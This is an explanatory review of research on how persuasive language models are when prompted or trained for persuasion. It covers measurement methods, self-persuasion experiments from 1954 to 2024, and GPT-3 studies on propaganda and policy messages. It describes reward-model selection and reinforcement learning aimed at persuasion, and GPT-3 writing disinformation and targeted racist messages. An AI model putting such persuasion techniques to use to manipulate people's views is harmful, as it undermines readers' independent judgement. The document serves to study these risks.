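# How persuasive language models are when only prompted, and what training or targeting adds

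## What prompting, training and persuasion mean here, and how a change of mind is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are computer programs that produce text. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments to measure how much this text changes people's views on politics and other public questions. In the simplest kind of study, researchers ask a model for an argument in favour of a policy, show it to some participants but not others, and compare the two groups' support for the policy afterwards. In the earliest of these studies, researchers used versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and did nothing to the model except give it a written instruction. Later teams trained models to persuade, let them hold conversations, or gave them information about the person they were trying to persuade.

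Opinions differ on how much this matters. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, review reasons for concern, including the cheap mass production of arguments for campaigns and fraud. They also review reasons for doubt. Advertisers and political campaigns have long refined persuasion, so models may add little, and messages for opposing sides may cancel each other out. The size of the effects bears on this dispute, but readers can interpret a reported size only if they know how researchers prompted or trained the model and how they measured the change of mind.

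### From continuing text to being rewarded for it

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is roughly a word or part of one. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training so that the model gives higher probability to the words that actually came next in a huge body of text.

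Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user changes only the text that the model continues, for instance by starting it with a request for a persuasive message. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) used only prompting in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. They asked for a message of about 200 words in favour of a public smoking ban, collected 50 of them, and gave each participant one at random.

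Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. This changes the model's weights, and it learns to produce similar text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 9,270 conversations that had strongly changed earlier participants' views.

A reward model is a separate model that predicts a score. *Levers* trained one on 56,283 persuasive conversations, each with a known change in the participant's view, to estimate how persuasive a given reply would be at that point in a conversation. At each turn, the chatbot produced 12 candidate replies (20 in a later study), the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. In the paper's tests on open models, this selection changed people's views more than fine-tuning did. Because it doesn't alter the chatbot's weights,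 outsiders can also use it on commercial models whose weights they can't change. However, it can choose only from replies the chatbot already produces.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a reply, a reward model or a person scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The altered model then repeats the cycle. Because the model generates its own training material instead of copying a fixed set of examples, as in fine-tuning, it can drift towards replies that no one ever wrote. Jones and Bergen see the risk in this, since a developer who rewards persuasion directly might end up with arguments that exploit weaknesses in human judgement that the developer does not understand. "Persuasion post-training" means any of these methods, including selection, when used to make a finished model more persuasive.

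### What "without fine-tuning" means for GPT-3

The GPT-3 versions in the experiments had already been trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that the original GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word of internet text, so users had to word their prompts carefully to get it to do tasks. To change this, the company paid people to write examples of good answers and to rank the model's outputs, trained a reward model on the rankings, and applied reinforcement learning. The raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. In January 2022, OpenAI made tuned models of this family the default for its customers.

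Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, used text-davinci-002. So did Bai and colleagues in their first study, before they moved to text-davinci-003. For months it was unclear how OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002. Many users assumed reinforcement learning, although OpenAI had mentioned in a footnote to its announcement that the versions on sale used a "similar but slightly different" method. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, corrected the assumption, and a commenter there relayed OpenAI's later description. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7, and had trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. According to another comment, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of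 previously trained models, so reinforcement learning may have shaped text-davinci-002 indirectly.

"Without fine-tuning" here means that the experimenters did no fine-tuning for persuasion. OpenAI had already done a good deal of fine-tuning to make the models follow instructions, and a request to persuade is an instruction. But nobody had rewarded these models for changing a reader's mind.

### Latent persuasion, active persuasion and self-persuasion

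El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist, which distinguishes it from coercion. It includes both rational persuasion, which relies on evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents the facts. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, since one conversation often contains both. An attitude scale cannot separate them, because a five-point shift counts the same whether the statistic that caused it was true or false.

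Definitions of persuasion usually involve intention, which is hard to attribute to a program. Jones and Bergen avoid having to decide whether a model has intentions by asking where its persuasive-looking output comes from. It can come from persuasive writing in the original training text, a reward during later training, or an instruction in the prompt.

In an experiment on people writing with a slanted assistant, Jakesch and colleagues introduced the term "latent persuasion" for influence that arises because a model produces some opinions more often than others. They contrast this with conventional persuasion, where someone crafts a message for an audience. A model may lean one way by accident, and its users and developers may not notice.

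"Active persuasion" here means output that someone has optimised to move an audience towards a chosen view. The degree of optimisation varies. Someone can prompt a model once to be persuasive, use a reward model to choose among a dozen replies at every turn, or use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to produce the kind of replies the reward model favours. Some cases fall between active and latent persuasion. A company that deliberately tilts its writing assistant has chosen the view, but if it never tunes the suggestions to what shifts users, they still influence users by the latent route.

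"Active" describes the persuader's role, not the listener's. When people change their attitudes because of arguments they produce themselves, psychologists call it self-persuasion. For example, someone who writes an essay for a position they reject may come to accept it with no persuader present. Someone who writes with a slanted assistant may be influenced in both ways, because the assistant supplies part of the argument and the writer supplies the rest.

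### The standard experiment

Nearly all the evidence comes from online survey experiments with paid volunteers. Researchers randomly assign each participant to a group, which makes the groups alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and every other trait. The treatment group reads a persuasive message or talks to a persuasive chatbot. The control group does something unrelated to the issue. Bai and colleagues, for example, had theirs read about subjects such as the history of skiing. Everyone then answers the same attitude questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference.

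The control group matters even when researchers also measure attitudes beforehand, because people's answers can change when they are asked again, whether or not they saw a persuasive message. A simple before-and-after comparison would include that change in the message's measured effect.

Whether to ask beforehand is a real choice. The gain is precision, because most of the spread in people's answers comes from opinions they already held, and a prior measurement lets the analyst take that spread out. The usual calculation fits the equation

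*answer after = a + b × treated + c × answer before*

where *treated* is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and *b* is the effect. The worry is that the early question alerts people to the topic, or that they stick to their first answer in order to look consistent. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* credits Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) with compelling evidence that asking twice makes estimates significantly more precise. Jakesch and colleagues nonetheless asked only afterwards, to keep participants from committing themselves. They had people recall their earlier opinion at the end instead, and found that the treatment had shifted the recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation.

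Some studies question participants again weeks later, as *Levers* did after a month. Durability is measured by how much of the effect remains. A study without such a follow-up measures the effect only in the minutes after the message.

The average change depends on who is counted. In their first two studies, Bai and colleagues left out people who already scored above 95 out of 100, because they had little or no room to move up. In the *Levers* experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, with some sign that the rate varied by condition. Uneven dropout can undo the balance created by random assignment, but the team got substantively the same results when it filled in the missing answers with those people's earlier ones.

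### Points, standard deviations and people

In an invented study, people rate their support for a policy from 0 (fully against) to 100 (fully for). The treated group averages 54 and the control group 50, with a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, of 25. The effect is 54 − 50 = 4 percentage points (pp), where one pp is one point on the scale. The standardised effect, *d*, is the difference divided by the standard deviation: 4 / 25 = 0.16. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated person would score higher than a randomly chosen control person about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

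The invented spread is realistic. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) treats 3.7 points on its scale as a *d* of 0.15, which implies a standard deviation of about 25.

A study can measure the effect more precisely if it asks the question before as well as after. Suppose each group has 500 people. With only an after-question, the 95% confidence interval around the 4 pp runs from roughly 0.9 to 7.1. If the study also asked beforehand, and the two answers correlate at 0.9, the interval narrows to about 2.7 to 5.3. Accounting for the earlier answers also reduces the unexplained spread from 25 to about 11, and an analyst who divides by that smaller number gets a *d* of 0.37 instead of 0.16. Values of *d* can be compared safely between studies only if they use the same kind of denominator.

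A shift of 4 pp is a change in the average score on a scale from 0 to 100, not the share of people who changed sides. If only four people in a hundred moved, each would have to go from 0 to 100 to produce that shift. Many other patterns give the same result, as these invented cases show. In each case, the starting average is 50, the standard deviation is 25, and supporters are those who score above 50 and opponents those who score below it.

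| Who moves | Average shift | Share who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Answers form a bell curve and everyone moves up 4 points | 4 pp | about 6% |
| Half start at 25, half at 75; the supporters rise to 83 | 4 pp | none |
| Half start at 25, half at 75; the opponents rise to 33 | 4 pp | none |
| Half start at 25, half at 75; one person in ten jumps from 25 to 65 | 4 pp | 10% |

Relative percentages can also mislead. In the *Levers* experiments, a prompt that told the model to rely on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 pp, against 8.34 pp for a basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues correctly describe this as 27% more persuasive, but the difference is a little over two points on the scale.

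### Pleasing the researcher, and answers that cost nothing

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find and change their answers to match. This looks like a serious concern in persuasion studies, because someone who has just read a one-sided argument for a carbon tax and is then asked about carbon taxes can probably guess what the study is testing.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this worry by repeating five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. They told a random subset about the purpose of the study, in some versions stating the hypothesis outright. On average, the information made no difference to the results. They also offered some participants money to answer as the researchers expected, but even this changed the results detectably only some of the time. In their review,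 *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) similarly conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem and that the likely distortion is limited.

A chatbot experiment supports the same conclusion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants the chatbot's instructions, including its goal of persuading them, before the conversation began. Their attitudes moved 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 with no disclosure. If people had mainly been playing along, telling them the desired answer should not have halved the shift. The test is indirect, because the stated goal belonged to a campaign, and participants may resist a campaign while still wanting to please a researcher. But the result makes demand an unlikely explanation for most of an effect that size.

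Even a sincere change in a survey answer may not carry over to behaviour. People can tick a higher number with little effort, minutes after the message and before any opponent replies, whereas a vote or a purchase takes time or money and comes later, after other people have had their say. Reports of behaviour are also unreliable. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) checked participants against turnout records for the 2024 US general election and found that 28% had reported voting when they had not. The study's estimated effects were nearly identical for accurate reporters and misreporters, so this kind of error need not bias a comparison between groups, but it does mean that a survey can't be treated as a count of votes.

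In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge people to sign real petitions and measured both support and signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). The method that raises support most may therefore not be the one that gets the most people to act. Percentage points also have a different meaning for each measure: a 12.8 pp rise in signing means that about 13 more people in every hundred signed, whereas a rise in support is a movement along an attitude scale.

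## What happens when people argue against their own view: experiments from 1954 to 2024

In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had some people give a talk for a position they disagreed with while others only listened. The speakers' private opinions moved further towards the position than the listeners' did. In a second study, in 1956, some participants improvised a speech, while others read out a prepared one and concentrated on their delivery. The improvisers changed their minds more, so saying the words aloud could not be the whole explanation. Janis and King thought that people persuade themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments for it.

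### One dollar or twenty

In 1953, Herbert Kelman tested how rewards affect people who argue against their own view, and found that a large reward changed their views less than a smaller one. This was unexpected if people persuade themselves by arguing, because a larger reward might make them try harder and change more. The comparison was flawed, though, because more people agreed to argue when the reward was larger, so Kelman's groups differed in more than the size of the reward.

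Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, set out a theory that predicts Kelman's result and tested it more cleanly. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two things they know do not fit together, such as "I found that boring" and "I just told someone it was fun". Festinger and Carlsmith expected its strength to depend on the ratio

*D / (D + C)*

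where *D* stands for everything that clashes with the statement and *C* for everything that justifies making it, such as payment. In an invented case where *D* is 4, a small payment worth 1 gives a ratio of 0.8 and a large payment worth 12 gives 0.25. One way to get rid of the discomfort is to decide that the task was fun after all. Someone with little justification has more discomfort to get rid of, so the smaller payment should change the opinion more.

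The participants were 71 male students at Stanford University. Each spent half an hour putting spools onto a tray and emptying it again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told students in two of the three groups that an assistant had failed to turn up, and offered to hire them to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. One group got a dollar for this and the other got twenty. The control group wasn't asked to do it. The person they spoke to was actually a young woman who worked for the researchers. Afterward, an interviewer asked all the students how enjoyable the tasks had been. The interviewer didn't know which group a student belonged to and appeared to be working on a separate survey, which gave the students less reason to please the experimenter.

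On a scale from −5 to +5, the average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the twenty-dollar group and +1.35 in the one-dollar group. Each group had 20 men, and the one-dollar group differed significantly from both others.

The averages leave out 11 men, for reasons such as suspecting the real purpose, refusing the job or telling the woman that the tasks were boring. Seven were from the original 27 in the one-dollar group and four from the original 24 in the twenty-dollar group. The men who would not go along with the story were probably the hardest to convince. If the seven excluded from the one-dollar group had rated the tasks as the control group did, the one-dollar average would have been about 0.9 instead of 1.35.

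### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

In the 1960s, Daryl Bem offered a different account, self-perception theory, which does not rely on discomfort. On this view, people often infer their own attitudes as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances. A man paid one dollar to praise a dull task has no obvious motive to lie, so he concludes that he must have quite liked it, while a man paid twenty concludes that he did it for the money.

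Janis and others developed the earlier idea about thinking up arguments into what they called biased scanning. In this account, someone who accepts the assignment searches memory only for arguments on the assigned side, then judges the position from that one-sided sample. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Effect of a larger payment | Effect of being free to refuse | Role of discomfort |
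|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Less change | More change | Drives the change |
| Self-perception | Less change | More change | None |
| Biased scanning | More change, if people think harder for the money | None, unless it affects how hard they think | None |

The one-dollar result fits the first two rows. It would fit the third only if the men paid one dollar had argued harder than the men paid twenty. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations to check this. Two raters who did not know which group each man was in scored the recordings for content, persuasiveness and time spent on the subject. The twenty-dollar men scored slightly higher on every measure. This is fair evidence that biased scanning did not cause the difference, though a recording of a two-minute chat doesn't show what the men were thinking.

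Varying payment caused problems, because a larger sum can also change how hard people work and who agrees to take part. Later researchers, including Linder, Cooper and Jones in 1967, varied freedom of choice instead. In the usual version, students write a short essay for a policy they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds half of them that they may refuse and instructs the other half to write. Students who had no choice can attribute the essay to the instruction, so they should feel less dissonance and change their views less.

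Varying how much choice people had still could not separate dissonance from self-perception, because both theories predict the same result. To tell them apart, researchers had to look for the discomfort that dissonance theory predicts. Elliot and Devine, for example, reported in 1994 that people felt discomfort when they wrote against their own view, and that it eased once they had changed their attitude.

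### Large effects from small groups

By the 2010s, the essay experiment had become the standard test of dissonance theory, and its effect seemed to have strong support. Kenworthy and colleagues (2011) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of *d* = 0.81. Another meta-analysis, by Kim and colleagues (2014), found 0.51. Both exceed the typical effect in social psychology, which is around 0.3 to 0.4.

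But the individual studies were small, often with about 20 people per group. Croyle and Cooper's much-cited 1983 experiment had three groups of ten students. Those who freely chose to write in favour of an alcohol ban on campus changed their attitudes more than the others, with a *d* of 2.40, about eight times the typical effect.

Published small studies overstate effects when journals prefer significant results. With ten people per group, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.94 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with 20 per group about 0.64. Smaller estimates tend to go unpublished, so the average of the published ones is too high. If the true effect were 0.26, a study with 20 people per group would find a significant result only about one time in eight.

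Researchers also often excluded participants who had not followed the essay instructions, sometimes a fifth of a group. These participants, like the men Festinger and Carlsmith left out, were probably the ones with the firmest views.

### The 2024 replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the essay experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on Croyle and Cooper's design and fixed the sample size, the exclusions and the main analyses before collecting any data. The main comparison of attitudes included the 3,822 students who remained after exclusions.

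In 37 of the laboratories, students first gave their opinion on a possible rise in tuition fees, or on another unpopular policy at two universities where fees did not suit. They used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). About two weeks later, on average, they came to the laboratory and read that a university committee was considering the change and wanted to hear from students. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

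- **Free choice, essay against their view.** The experimenter told students that taking part was entirely up to them, asked whether they were willing and had them sign a form. They then had up to five minutes to write arguments in favour of the rise.
- **No choice, essay against their view.** Students wrote the same essay, but the experimenter simply told them to begin.
- **Free choice, neutral essay.** Students suggested other topics for future committees to look into.

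The third group improved on Croyle and Cooper, whose second control group had argued for its own side. Arguing for a view people already hold can strengthen it and so widen the gap. The experimenters also did not know which essay a free-choice student would write, so they could not nudge one group more than the other.

| Average | Free choice, against own view | No choice, against own view | Free choice, neutral essay |
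|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the first survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Free choice made no significant difference to support afterwards (*d* = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04) or to the change in support since the first survey (*d* = 0.02). The confidence intervals for both effects lie far below the 0.51 and 0.81 reported in the meta-analyses.

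Compared with writing the neutral essay, writing against their own view raised students' support for the rise by a *d* of 0.26, or 0.31 when measured as change. This is roughly 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The students still opposed the rise by a wide margin. The neutral group had also become somewhat more favourable since the first survey, so without that group the effect of the essay would have looked about twice as large.

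Freedom to refuse did make people less likely to follow the instructions. In the free-choice group, 11% refused to write or wrote something other than what the researchers asked for, compared with 6% in the no-choice group. Dropping these people, as older studies did, barely changed the comparison between the two groups (a *d* of 0.02).

The replication probably did not miss an effect of choice as large as the older literature suggests. Students without a choice rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, so many of them cannot have felt forced, and a defender of the theory could argue that the contrast was too weak. But students with a choice rated their freedom two points higher (*d* = 0.77), which should have been enough for an effect that large to show in their attitudes. Poor execution is also an unlikely explanation, since some of the laboratories had found the effect in earlier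 work. The results did not differ significantly between laboratories, although the test for such differences came fairly close (*p* = 0.07).

### What is left of dissonance theory

The result counts most against the versions of dissonance theory that treat free choice as essential. It is easier to reconcile with Festinger's original idea, which centred on inconsistency, because the students who wrote against their view changed their attitudes more and felt worse. Willem Sleegers, one of the two lead authors, took this position in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, saying that the shift "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory.

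The support is weaker than it sounds. Unlike the neutral essay, the essay against students' own view both created an inconsistency and made them spend several minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees. Either could have changed their attitudes, and Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out the effect of thinking of reasons.

Their data on feelings also fit dissonance theory poorly. If discomfort drove the change, controlling for it should have shrunk the gap in attitudes between the two essay groups, but the gap grew. Among students who freely wrote against their view, those who felt more conflicted supported the rise less. The team warns against reading too much into these results, because it had not designed the study to test the role of feelings and asked about them only after measuring attitudes. The discomfort may just be what people feel when they argue for something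 they dislike.

Self-perception theory explains the results no better. Vaidis and colleagues count the discomfort as evidence against it, because the theory doesn't involve such feelings. The lack of an effect of choice seems a more direct problem, since people who infer their attitudes from their behaviour should infer less from an essay they had to write. Biased scanning, or some other process of thinking up arguments, is the easiest to reconcile with the results because it requires neither free choice nor discomfort.

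*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, looks at evidence from outside the laboratory. It finds that military conscription does not produce the self-justification that dissonance theory predicts, that hazing in student fraternities does not predict greater solidarity, and that cults tend not to survive a failed prophecy. These findings are evidence against dissonance theory but not against self-persuasion by argument, because conscripts and fraternity recruits go through something unpleasant without having to argue for it.

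### Debaters who get their side at random

Competitive debating is close to a natural test of whether arguments alone are enough to persuade the person making them. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international competitions that randomly assign experienced debaters to argue for or against a motion. Everyone knows the assignment is random, so debaters can fully explain why they are arguing their side and have no reason to infer a personal belief from it. Many also have no strong prior view that their assigned side could contradict.

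The study covered 473 debaters and 19 motions at four competitions. Debaters learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes and filled in a survey just before the debate began. They filled in another after the debate, which lasted an hour. Schwardmann and colleagues measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement useful to one side was true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement concerned how many UK citizens saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.
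- **Confidence.** They gave the probability that the side proposing the motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. This measures faith in the case and leaves out faith in one's own skill.
- **Donations.** They divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, choosing among nine possible splits.

Accurate answers to the first two raised a debater's chance of winning a cash prize, so a distorted belief had a cost.

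After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides already differed by 7.2 points out of 100 in their factual beliefs and by 5.9 points in confidence. The gap in donations was a tenth of a step and not statistically significant. The table compares the gaps before and after the debate. Its confidence figures come from the two online competitions, the only ones where participants answered that question both times.

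| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (points out of 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence (points out of 100, online only) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Donations (steps) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

All three gaps between the two sides were significant after an hour of debate, and none had changed significantly from before. The debaters had listened to each other, since they could name more arguments for the opposing side afterwards (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). The difference in factual beliefs between debaters whose political leanings matched a motion and the rest also shrank, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Hearing the opposing arguments seems to have weakened the influence of the opinions people already held, but not the influence of the side they had to defend.

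The standardised gaps before the debate were 0.26 for factual beliefs, 0.23 for confidence and 0.05 for donations. Their average is about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. They suspect that journals favour large effects and that laboratory researchers pick topics on which people are easy to sway. The debaters' 0.26 happens to match the figure for the student essays, but it measures the gap between two groups moving in opposite directions, so each side moved about half that far from neutral. The essay figure measures the full distance from a neutral group.

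Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much distortion in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. The judges at the online competitions, who knew the debating world well, predicted the distortion and even overestimated it for factual beliefs, so knowing about self-persuasion evidently doesn't protect people from it.

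The debaters' preparation partly supports the biased-scanning account. On average, they came up with nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs, 44% of the effect on confidence and 58% of the small effect on donations. Much of the shift in factual beliefs must therefore have another source.

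### Producing arguments compared with reading them

One possible source is that people judge arguments differently once they know which side they must take. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, told students they would write essays supporting either a general or a specialised college education. The students then judged the validity of arguments from both sides and gave their opinion, but never wrote the essays.

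Opinions still shifted in both experiments, which had 66 and 50 students. Those told to argue for specialised education ended up about two points more favourable to it, on a scale from 0 to 20, than students with the same starting view who expected to argue against it. Students who expected to defend their own view accepted arguments for it and dismissed the rest, while those who expected to argue the opposite view accepted about as many arguments from each side. This suggests a change to the biased scanning explanation, since people normally favour arguments for what they already think and the assignment may work partly by cancelling that bias.

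Greenwald's students changed their minds without writing an essay, which raises the question of whether producing arguments changes people's views more than reading them does. The answer also matters for people who share the writing with an AI assistant. Older studies mostly found that producing arguments has the larger effect. Little (1972), in *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, lists six studies from 1954 to 1965 in which people who made the case changed more than people who received it. However, these studies come from the same period as the small dissonance experiments, and the 2024 replication cannot confirm them because it had no group that only read the arguments.

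There is less evidence on how long the change lasts. Little cites three studies from the 1960s in which the effects of active participation outlasted those of passive exposure. At the online debating competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues asked about factual beliefs again on the second day, and the gap between the sides was still 80% as large as it had been after the debates. Debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion in between. The competitions lasted only two days, so the researchers could not track the effect for longer.

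Arguing the other side can also fail. Across the debating motions, the effect on factual beliefs ranged from a *d* of 0.83, for hiring private military companies against terrorists, to −0.28, for seizing empty homes during a housing shortage. Estimates for single motions are imprecise, so the negative effect may be due to chance, but the motions differed overall by more than chance would explain.

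In two experiments, Little tested the idea that improvising changes people's attitudes because it keeps them too busy to think of objections. Students either improvised or read an argument against their own view, which was a speech in the first experiment and a letter in the second. The improvisers tended to think of more objections than the readers, and their attitudes generally changed no more than the readers' did. In the first experiment, Little also made speaking harder for some students by playing their voices back to them with a 0.42-second delay. Overall, the extra effort did not increase attitude change, though some dissonance theorists would expect it to because people want to justify hard work.

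In the letter experiment, improvising worked better than reading only when Little had explicitly told students to look for counterarguments. Little suspected that the method works best when people believe that whoever asked them to argue has good intentions.

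## Persuasive messages from a prompted GPT-3, 2020 to 2023

In the older experiments, the arguments came from the participants or from other people. After OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, researchers could have a program write them. Propagandists might do the same, and WIRED's *GPT-3 Can Write Disinformation Now* reported in 2021 that OpenAI had warned of this.

### What researchers expected in 2021

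Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) spent six months testing GPT-3, which was not yet open to the public. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) describes how it did on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. It did best at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. It could expand a headline into a medium-length story, but did so consistently only after fine-tuning. It could also rewrite a news article to fit a different worldview and imitate the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Within minutes, a person working with GPT-3 had credible messages targeting people by race or religion, but the model used stereotypes and racist language.

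The sixth task was to change people's minds on two foreign policy questions, the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. A person and GPT-3 together wrote short messages on both. After survey respondents saw five messages, the share who opposed the sanctions doubled.

A doubling may still be a rise of only a few points. People also chose which of GPT-3's messages to show, so the result measures the combined effect of the model's writing and human selection.

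Buchanan and colleagues expected propagandists to work in this way too. They concluded that GPT-3 would help the people in a disinformation campaign produce far more messages of moderate to high quality, but would not replace all of those people. In Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), Buchanan said the model's real power was scale, because operators could try many variants of a message. The group considered its results a low estimate, since real propagandists would have more resources and fewer scruples.

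### GPT-3 compared with real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared GPT-3 with propagandists. They collected six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably backed by Iran or Russia. They took one main claim from each, for instance that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall.

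The researchers used davinci, the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, so they gave it examples to continue instead of asking it for an article. For each topic, the prompt contained three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects, which set the style and length, and one or two sentences with the main point of the original article. GPT-3 then produced three articles per topic, and the researchers discarded only outputs that were too long or too short.

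In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the six topics, some by the propagandists and some by GPT-3. As a control, they also rated the claims from the other four topics without reading about them. Agreement with the claims was 24.4% without an article, 43.5% after an article by GPT-3, and 47.4% after one by the propagandists. The effects were similar across parties, demographic groups and levels of news consumption.

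The 19-point rise is much larger than the shifts of a few points in most persuasion studies, but it is in the share of people who agreed, not in their position on an attitude scale. Most of the claims also concerned distant events, such as the motive for American attacks in Syria, on which many readers probably had no firm opinion. The article may have been nearly all they knew about the subject.

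The design may also have favoured GPT-3. The researchers told the model which claim to make and then asked readers about that claim, while a propagandist may have been trying to make a different point. As a check, they also asked readers how trustworthy and well written the articles were, and GPT-3 did at least as well as the propagandists. That standard was fairly low, since only 38.7% of readers found the propagandists' articles trustworthy and 52.4% found them well written.

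*Generative propaganda* (2025) later made a similar comparison for a real campaign, using a survey experiment to test a state-backed site's articles on the war in Ukraine from before and after the site adopted AI tools. According to Dolan's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (2025), the site published significantly more after the change, and its articles were no less credible or persuasive.

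### GPT-3 compared with ordinary people

Changing someone's opinion on gun control is probably harder than getting them to accept an unfamiliar claim about Syria. Bai and colleagues tried to change opinions on gun control and five other policies in three experiments on 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. They preregistered all three, recording their questions and planned analyses in advance.

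Participants rated their support for a policy on several questions with scales from 0 to 100, read one message and then answered the questions again. In the first two experiments, on a public smoking ban and an assault weapons ban, the researchers assigned them at random to one of four groups:

- **GPT-3.** Participants read one of 50 messages from the model.
- **Human writers.** They read one of 50 messages by people recruited online. These writers had the same instructions as GPT-3, and the author of the most persuasive message would get $100. All of them supported the policy at 60 or above.
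- **GPT-3 with a human picker.** They read a GPT-3 message that another supporter of the policy had picked from five as the most likely to persuade.
- **Control.** They read a text on an unrelated subject.

The third experiment had only a GPT-3 group and a control group. It covered a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration, with 15 messages for each.

The table gives the effect of each kind of message in points on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with the control group. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

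| Policy | Participants | GPT-3 | Human writers | GPT-3 with a human picker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 1,203 | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) |
| Assault weapons ban | 2,016 | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) |
| Four other policies, average | 1,610 | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) | not tested | not tested |

GPT-3 moved opinion in all three experiments, and about as far as the human writers did in the two that included them. GPT-3's effect was 0.26 points larger than theirs for the smoking ban (−1.60 to 2.12) and 0.52 points smaller for the assault weapons ban (−1.74 to 0.70). These intervals rule out a gap of many points, but they are wide relative to the effects, which were only a few points. On assault weapons, GPT-3 could have been 1.7 points less persuasive than the human writers, whose effect was 2.35 points.

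In exploratory analyses of the first two experiments, GPT-3's messages moved strong Democrats about five points more than strong Republicans. The average effects were small, so strong Republicans can hardly have moved. The gap was similar for human-written messages, at about four points.

GPT-3's messages, unlike the human ones, also worked better on people who already favoured the policy. Someone whose support started at 80 moved about three points more than someone who started at 20. So part of the shift came from supporters becoming firmer rather than opponents changing their minds. All six policies would have the government do more, so the experiments can't show whether GPT-3 would have done as well arguing the other side.

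### What a human editor adds

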